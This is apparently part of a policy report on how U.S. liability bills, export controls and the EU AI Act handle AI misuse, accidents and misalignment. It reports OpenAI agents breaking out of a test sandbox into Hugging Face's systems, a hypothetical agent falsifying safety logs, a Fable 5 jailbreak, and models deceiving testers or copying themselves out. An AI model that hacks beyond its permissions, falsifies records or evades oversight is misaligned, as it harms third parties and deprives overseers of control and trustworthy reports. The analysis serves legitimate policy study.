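Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at the September 2026 hearing, illustrated the gap in criminal law by suggesting that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI break-in, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why an indictment would be hard to obtain. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. No human at OpenAI told the agents to break in or suggested it. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider such a charge under current law.

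Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's computers could say it did not know they might, because everyone since has had warning. This is a good argument that a company which lets it happen again is reckless, but it is less convincing under the present statute, because knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that one of them is inside a particular company's servers today. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, therefore warned that current law might hold nobody liable for an agent's conduct, even when the same conduct by a person would be a crime (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

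Ohm was more hopeful about civil law. He told the senators that victims could already sue under state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law", Liu reports, and wanted Congress to make the rules clearer. One of his proposals would amend the hacking law so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The law already lets some victims sue, but only if someone has violated it, so the problem of intent remains.

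His other main proposal was strict liability for the gravest harms. Liu reports that it would apply when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, while LaCasse describes it as covering serious injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident. The difference matters for the power grid in case B, which involves extensive damage to infrastructure but no cyberattack. Under either version, a victim would not have to prove intent, and a court would not have to decide whether the cause was misuse, an accident or misalignment. Neither version would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and hit a company that few people would call critical infrastructure.

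### The suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, the day before the hearing. Liu reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer-access law in the Hugging Face incident. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit was "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

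An injunction makes sense after misalignment, since the money lost at Hugging Face was small compared with what another break-in might cost. It would also bind the company, which can change how it trains and contains its agents. But California courts generally punish a breach of an injunction only if it was wilful, so if OpenAI's agents broke out again against the company's wishes, the parties could end up arguing about intent again.

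### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley on 29 September 2025, the same day as the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. The text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), classifies AI systems as products. A victim could win against a developer in any of four ways, by showing on the balance of probabilities that harm resulted from:

- careless design
- a careless failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
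- a specific promise about the product that turned out to be false
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The bill would make developers strictly liable for dangerous defects, even if they had taken all possible care. The federal attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue, normally within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. Companies could not use their terms and conditions to make customers give up these rights. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that usually favours business, so the bill's approach is less radical than it may sound.

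The sponsors were thinking mainly of children. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died "after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot". *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes him comparing AI with a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. Durbin said greedy companies had designed chatbots to protect their profits. Nobody wanted those teenagers to die, so these cases are mostly accidents caused by poor design, and product liability is a natural answer to them.

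The bill is an imperfect fit for the power grid case because it focuses on the developer. A power company that licensed the model would be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified the model, had intentionally misused it contrary to its intended purpose, or had to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or out of the court's reach. The family might still have a negligence claim under state law over the decision to connect the model to the switches, since the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

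For misuse, the most important words in the bill are "or misused", which make it harder for a developer to argue that a user's crime broke the chain of responsibility, provided the crime was reasonably foreseeable. But a large exception would spare the developer strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". If a criminal downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, the developer will argue that the retraining was the sole cause, and the victims will answer that the model already contained the dangerous knowledge.

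A rule about evidence would give some help to people harmed by misaligned AI. A court could infer that a product was defective, without proof of the specific defect, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident. Software that works properly does not usually falsify safety records, so the injured workers in case C could use this rule. But the rule applies to claims of careless design, for which the workers would normally also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. That requirement is badly drafted. It uses the language of the strict liability claim, "unreasonably dangerous", but cites the careless design claim, so a judge would have to decide whether people who sue under strict liability must also prove that an alternative existed.

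Hugging Face might recover nothing under the bill. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the prototype that was mainly responsible, and the bill's tests for most defects apply as of "the time of sale or distribution". It is also unclear whether a company can sue. A heading refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue mentions individuals and classes of individuals, and the bill defines an individual and a corporation as different kinds of person. If the drafters wanted businesses to be able to sue, they should add them to the section on who may sue.

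### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A year later, Hawley made much the same argument about products when discussing agents that break into other people's computers. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he told the 2026 hearing, according to Roll Call. He and Durbin had first used this argument for accidents, and he was now applying it to misalignment. But the bill he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced on 1 October is quite different from the AI LEAD Act. It would extend the federal hacking law to the operators and developers of AI agents, with both civil and criminal penalties.

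The fullest description of the bill comes from a Taiwanese journalist, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers, including for conspiracy and attempts. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

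This bill fits the Hugging Face break-in very well. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skill, so it could not deny knowing that they had some. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the warning signs the company missed from late May would weaken its defense. Prosecutors would not have to show that any human wanted the break-in.

It also covers misuse. If a criminal used an agent to attack a water utility, as happened in Monterrey, the developer could be liable for lacking reasonable safeguards. The drafters specified one kind of harm, hacking, and left its cause open. That is a reasonable choice, but "reasonable safeguards" then means both refusing criminals' requests and containing the company's own agents, and a company could do the first well while neglecting the second. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* conflates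 the two problems in a single sentence, which describes the senators as seeking liability for "the misuse of these systems" and gives attacks by rogue agents as the reason.

The bill's standard for a developer's state of mind may cause trouble in the Senate. Roll Call reported that Hawley wanted to punish "reckless" design, which means ignoring a known danger. In 葉's account, the bill would require only that a developer should have known about its agent's abilities and lacked reasonable safeguards, which is closer to ordinary negligence. Many lawyers would object to sending someone to prison for that. The sponsors could keep the lower standard for civil suits and require recklessness for crimes.

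The bill would not cover cases A or B, since neither making a pathogen nor misreading a sensor is hacking. It would cover case C only if the agent had entered a part of the company's computer system that was closed to it.

### The CLAIM Act

Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who also cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. She had not yet introduced it as a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

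This proposal deals most directly with misalignment. The injured workers in case C would have to show that the agent caused their injuries, but not that anyone intended the harm, foresaw it or could have trained the agent better. The developer would have to pay for mistakes that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Supporters would count this as an advantage, because it gives the developer a reason to find out how. The draft would cover the power grid case if the model balancing the grid counted as an agent. It may not cover case A, since a model that answers a question about pathogens is not obviously acting as an agent.

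| Proposal | Who could sue or prosecute | What they would have to prove | Danger the sponsors cited | Risk it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | Careless design, poor warnings, a false promise or a dangerous defect | Chatbots that harm children | Accidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general, with civil liability as well | For developers, knowledge (actual or expected) of the hacking ability and no reasonable safeguards | Agents that hack websites and networks | Misalignment and misuse, if the harm is hacking |
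| CLAIM Act (draft) | People harmed by an agent | That the agent caused the harm | Misconduct by agents | Misalignment and accidents |

### Harms too large to pay for

Even a perfect liability law cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution that costs $500 million a year would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent. The precaution would prevent an average of $9 billion of damage a year (0.9 percent of $1 trillion), far more than it costs. But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of just $90 million a year (0.9 percent of $10 billion). A company that thought only about money would not pay for it, however large an award a court could make.

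The AI LEAD Act lets victims sue the deployer when the developer is insolvent. That helps if the deployer is a large bank and the damage is modest, but few deployers could pay for the damage from a pandemic either.

Compulsory insurance would help more. If the law made the company in this example carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would fall by about $900 million a year once the company took the precaution, so the precaution would be worth its price of $500 million. The company would pay for the risk every year, before anything had gone wrong, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards. The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research into combining approaches to liability for AI agents, and insurance is an obvious candidate.

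Insurance works only if the insurer can tell a safe company from a dangerous one. For accidents, it can use records of past failures, as car insurers do. For misuse, it can check whether a company guards its model weights and blocks suspicious users. For misalignment, it would face the same difficulty as the government's testers, since a model may recognise an inspection and behave differently. AI losses are also harder to spread than losses from house fires, because thousands of customers may use copies of one model, and a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. Insurers would therefore limit their cover, and above that limit the company would again have little to lose, so for the largest harms a law has to require the precaution directly.

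### Objections to developer liability

The most common objection is cost. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that the AI LEAD Act would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping America ahead. It also quotes the bill's broad definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. Reason has a point about the definition, because almost any persuasive chatbot might distort somebody's behaviour. Supporters answer the objection about cost by saying that society already bears the risk. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift that risk to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues. The AI LEAD Act would also burden foreign competitors in the American market, because they could not offer their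 systems in the United States without naming an agent there to receive lawsuits. However, a lawsuit would be of little use against an anonymous developer abroad.

Others say that existing law is enough. Stanciuc reports that Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that describes strict liability, which would require a new law much like Trahan's. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled under current law whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The White House's new AI task force threatened companies with unspecified consequences if they did not report and fix incidents.

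Some legislators think the blame belongs with the user. The RISE Act, a bill by U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or engineers use their products at work. It would not protect them from claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. According to PYMNTS, developers would get this immunity only if they published a description of the model and its key design specifications. This is a fair arrangement for accidents that a professional could catch, such as a wrong dose in a draft prescription, but a bad one for misalignment, because doctors and engineers can't be expected to notice a model's hidden aims.

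The objection is strongest for misuse of models that anyone can download. Their developers can no longer cut off a criminal's access, so strict liability for every crime that follows might end open releases. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly released weights, or a duty to keep weights secure. A duty of security is the better rule for theft, because a company would know what it has to do. But it makes no sense for a company that publishes its weights. For those models, legislators would have to decide whether the benefits of open release justify leaving some victims with nobody to sue.

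## Which of the risks do export controls address?

Members of Congress who worry about hostile governments usually propose export controls, since lawsuits are little use against such governments. Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. They can reduce misuse by foreign states, but they do almost nothing about an accident at an American power company or a misaligned model in an American laboratory, because nothing crosses a border in those cases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to take two American models off the market.

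### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. For AI chips, this depends mainly on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the government still allows Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case, and Congress now wants to bar the next generation, Blackwell.

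A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in a data centre elsewhere. A November 2026 rule restricts American chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Enforcement is patchy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Outsiders also see little of the licensing process. In November Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign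 Affairs Committee, had to use a power in the export law to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

Models are harder to control than chips. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Most foreign users never receive the weights anyway, because they send questions to a server and get answers back. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power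 over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hardly anything is left to license. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work then, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since anyone who wants to run or retrain a large model needs them.

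### The three cases at the border

In case A, an amateur gets help with a pathogen. If the amateur lives in Ohio, export controls are irrelevant. If the amateur lives abroad, a control on remote access could block the request, but nationality is a poor guide to danger, because nearly all foreign users are harmless and some dangerous users are American. Chip controls might help indirectly, because a foreign developer with fewer chips may take longer to build a model that is good at biology. That would delay any release of the model's weights without safeguards, which is useful because nobody can recall the weights after release.

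Export controls do not address case B, because the model that misreads the sensors, the power company that runs it and the people who lose electricity are all in the same country.

The same is true of case C, the agent with the altered log, if an American developer sells it to an American company. If the developer were Chinese, a shortage of chips might weaken or delay the agent, which would limit the damage it could do but would not improve its aims. A licensing officer examines the buyer of the chips, and a respectable buyer can have a misaligned model. OpenAI did not need a licence for the chips its agents used in the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would have had no trouble getting one.

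### The chip bills of this Congress

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The bill addressed a shortage of chips at home, rather than misuse, accidents or misalignment. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill.

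Three other bills have made more progress. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the annual defence authorization act.

| Bill | Main provisions | What it could reduce | Status on 4 December 2026 |
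|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get the first chance to buy advanced chips | A shortage of chips at home | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limits on their use of such chips in data centres abroad; 30 days for Congress to block other licences | Misuse by foreign states | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
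| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling, and so misuse by foreign states | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines | China's ability to make its own advanced chips | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

The sponsors mostly describe the danger in terms of where chips end up. Under the Chip Security Act, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, a security mechanism must show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The passage doesn't specify what anyone might do with the chip there. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, also focused on location when she summed them up, saying that "any chip that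 leaves the United States should be tagged". The Senate Banking Committee's notice announced the December hearing as *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, which could refer to a military or a commercial advantage.

The export provision of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework was vague in the same way, for a practical reason. A seller cannot know whether a chip will help a ministry monitor dissidents, an army plan a strike or a shop predict demand. A rule based on the chip's destination is crude, but customs officers can apply it.

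Legislators conflate risks when they offer chip controls as an answer to loss of control, but not when they present them as a measure against foreign rivals. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came close to conflation, since it followed testimony about loss of control and restricted exports without addressing that danger. But the export restrictions may well have been a response to Amodei's request to keep AI from "bad actors", so the evidence for conflation is suggestive at best. At the "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026, senators brought up China mostly as a reason not to slow down.

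### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model with safeguards to prevent its use for hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

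Lutnick's stated reason was misuse by foreign states. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a more ordinary worry. The company understood that officials had learned of a Fable 5 jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter that weekend.

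Both explanations concern misuse. Nobody suggested that the models had disobeyed Anthropic.

The order was poorly suited even to this danger. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so if Anthropic had been able to do what Lutnick required, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto lost access. Anthropic would also have had to shut out foreign engineers who might have helped repair the safeguards. The complete shutdown, which Lutnick had not ordered, protected people from criminals of every nationality.

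The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and access to both models returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to extra safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. If the safeguards were the reason, the government used a trade restriction to get a safety problem fixed.

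### A law written for something else

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters the department had never used it before. The second allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. BIS has long sent "is-informed" letters of this general kind to American chip companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.

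Mayer Brown lists several ways the order stretched these powers. The export law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, but Lutnick did not identify one. He treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the department's own published opinions. He also used a provision tied to particular countries to restrict all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

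On 18 June, four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the finding about military intelligence, and whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same capability. The question about other models matters most for misuse, because a foreign intelligence service that loses access to one model will use another if it is just as good.

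Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced similar questions at a House Foreign Affairs hearing in July. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not required to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly took the form of private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next AI company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal", S&P Global reports, though a scheme that depends on such a threat is only partly voluntary.

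The improvised use of export controls had some justification. If the danger had been as serious as Lutnick believed, waiting for Congress would have been reckless, and the government had no other obvious way to act within hours. Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a transparent process set out in statute.

Officials who use a law written for another purpose have to describe the danger in terms that fit that law. Export law applies only when something foreign is involved. A month after the order, OpenAI's unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face during a test. A similar order could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the prototype, but their American colleagues could still have run the same test with the same result.

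### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The best argument for using chip controls against misalignment is that they could give researchers more time to learn how to control more capable models. A company that expects to be overtaken is unlikely to give its researchers that time. If chip controls keep Chinese developers further behind, American companies can stop when a test goes badly without being overtaken. On this view, a law against foreign misuse also reduces misalignment at home, and it addresses the worry Peters and Ernst expressed about China pulling ahead.

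But American companies also compete with each other. Suppose chip controls lengthen an American company's lead over China from six months to 12, and its nearest American rival is two months behind. If the company stops for three months, that rival overtakes it, despite the longer lead over China. Kokotajlo described such a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. American companies can use a longer lead over China only if a law or an agreement makes them slow down together.

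The events of 2026 give little reason to think that companies voluntarily use a lead to improve safety. The senators who feared in September that the United States would lose its lead assumed that it had one. OpenAI presumably had the same lead in the early summer, when it missed warning signs about its agents for weeks. One company's failure does not prove that a lead is never useful, and OpenAI might have been even more careless with a smaller one.

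None of the provisions that Faisal describes in the three chip bills would make a company use the extra time for safety. Congress could add such a condition, or pass the chip bills together with something like the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would at least notice if a company's safeguards had fallen behind. The controls may also increase structural risk, because a government that cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to make its own and to take chances to catch up. The MATCH Act would make it harder for that government to produce chips but would not stop it from taking chances.

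### Could chip tracking verify a limit on training?

Any agreement between countries to limit the training of very large models would need a way to detect violations, and the Chip Security Act might provide part of it. The Act would allow checks including inspections, statements by the company that holds the chips, and signals from the chips.

The last of these location checks is the hardest to fake. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip cannbe more than 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

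The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says its representatives privately disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster's account is easy to believe, however, because Nvidia announced at the end of November that some of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

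Knowing where chips are lets an inspector estimate the most computation their owner could use for training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would take a little over three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while 10,000 chips would take less than four months. An inspector who knew that a site held only 1,000 chips would therefore not need to worry about it reaching the threshold for some time.

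At the larger site, the inspector would need to know what the chips were doing. Location tracking alone would not show whether 10,000 chips were training a dangerous model or translating menus, and it would not find chips that China had made for itself.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, points out that the Act's inspections are only "periodic", so a company could learn when the inspectors were coming and move smuggled chips out first. Nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice to prevent this kind of evasion. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement. Both problems would be fairly easy to fix. Persuading another country to accept such checks in a treaty would be harder, because it would expect the United States to accept them too, and the Act covers only chips that have gone abroad.

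## Do parliaments in Europe, Britain and Canada separate the risks better?

An agreement to limit training would need partners outside the United States, and the most likely partners classify AI risks in their own ways. The European Union separates the risks most clearly. Its code of practice for the most powerful models treats weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation as separate risks, but applies nearly the same duties to all four. British parliamentary committees have grouped risks more by severity and timing than by cause, and Canada's main AI bill defined harm without regard to its cause.

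### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some AI systems by their use and general-purpose models by their capability. The power grid in case B falls mainly under the rules on use. A system that serves as a safety component in the electricity supply counts as "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. This part of the law therefore deals mostly with accidents of this kind. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, by contrast, covered both high-risk uses and general-purpose models in a single licensing proposal.

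The Act imposes extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models because they may pose a "systemic risk". It explains this idea in recital 110, which gives reasons for the law but is not binding by itself. The recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, lists dangers that international bodies have identified, beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The drafters evidently knew that misuse and misalignment were different, but they then listed weapons, hacking and self-replication as if these were further risks. Weapons and hacking are mostly forms of misuse, and a model that copies itself without permission is an example of lost control. Unreliability appears in a different sentence, among the factors that influence systemic risk.

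The binding definition, in Article 3(65), covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention causes, so it makes no difference whether a terrorist or a misaligned agent releases a pathogen. However, the words "specific to" probably exclude many accidents, because a small, old model can misread a sensor too.

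According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from cyberattack. None of these duties varies with the type of risk. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Such testing, like the jailbreaking tests in S. 2938, suits misuse better than misalignment.

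### Four risks in the code of practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

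Every signatory has to assess four "specified" risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Closest risk | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents, including making weapons easier to obtain | Misuse | "Accidents" could mean a leak from a laboratory or an error by the model |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Misalignment | A technical fault could have the same effect |
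| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Misuse | An agent that attacks on its own might belong here, under loss of control, or under both |
| Harmful manipulation | Help with distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Misuse | A model might also manipulate people in pursuit of its own aims |

The code's definition of loss of control is better than the one in S. 2938 because it depends on what people can no longer do, such as direct a system or switch it off. A furniture shop's chatbot that helps with algebra would not qualify, since the shop can still do both. The agent in case C might qualify, because a company that receives a falsified log cannot reliably direct its agent. The code also separates this outcome from its causes by mentioning misalignment and deception as possible sources.

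Samwald and his co-chairs separate the causes more fully in an appendix on the sources of risk. It lists misalignment with human intent separately from "lack of performance reliability". It also lists malicious actors' motivation to misuse a model, and the use of a model for tasks that do not match its capabilities, which could describe the power company in case B. Another item, "lawlessness", means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. California's SB 53 makes a similar comparison with human conduct, but only for a few crimes.

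Accidents are not one of the four specified risks. Signatories must consider major accidents and threats to infrastructure when they look for other systemic risks, but they need to go further only if they find one. Fundamental rights have the same lower status. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts put them on the core list, but the third draft moved them off because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know many of the ways it is used. The drafters thought the companies building products on a model should be responsible for these effects. The same argument applies to infrastructure such as the power grid. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since interpreted the law more broadly. When enforcement began in August 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's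 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Do the duties differ by risk?

Parliaments in Europe, Britain and Canada mostly do not separate the risks better. Under the code, a provider identifies and analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. CSET notes that the provider must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable. Until then, the provider may not continue to develop, sell or use the model. The code is stricter than S. 2938, which sets no standard that a model must meet, although the company writes its own standard under the code.

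Using one process for every risk has some drawbacks. For each specified risk, the company must define levels of danger by what the model can do, and it may add what the model tends to do. Capability is the right starting point for weapons and a cautious one for loss of control, since a model that cannot evade its overseers will not evade them, whatever its aims. But once a model can evade them, its tendencies matter most, and the company doesn't have to measure those. The code also suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. That period, like the 30 days in the American voluntary framework, suits tests for weapons better than tests for deception.

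A shortcut in the code has a similar weakness. A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A new model that is equally capable but more deceptive would pass the benchmarks, so it would need outside evaluation only if someone had already noticed the difference.

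The required safeguards also focus more on misuse. They must withstand "adversarial pressure", and the examples are jailbreaking and retraining a model to remove its protections. Defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards appear only in a list of optional examples.

However, Samwald and colleagues did adapt a few duties to particular risks. When evaluating a model, a signatory has to do three things that correspond quite well to misuse, misalignment and accidents:

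- match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model
- minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by hiding its abilities
- match the setting in which people are expected to use the model.

The code's security rules group the risks under one heading but set different protections for them. The code defines "insider threats" to include disgruntled employees, models that copy themselves out of the company, and accidental leaks. A single heading is reasonable because all of these start inside the company's defences. The protections include background checks for people and sandboxes for models. A sandbox is a closed computing environment, like the one that failed at OpenAI.

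The reporting deadlines depend on the harm rather than its cause.

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report, after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

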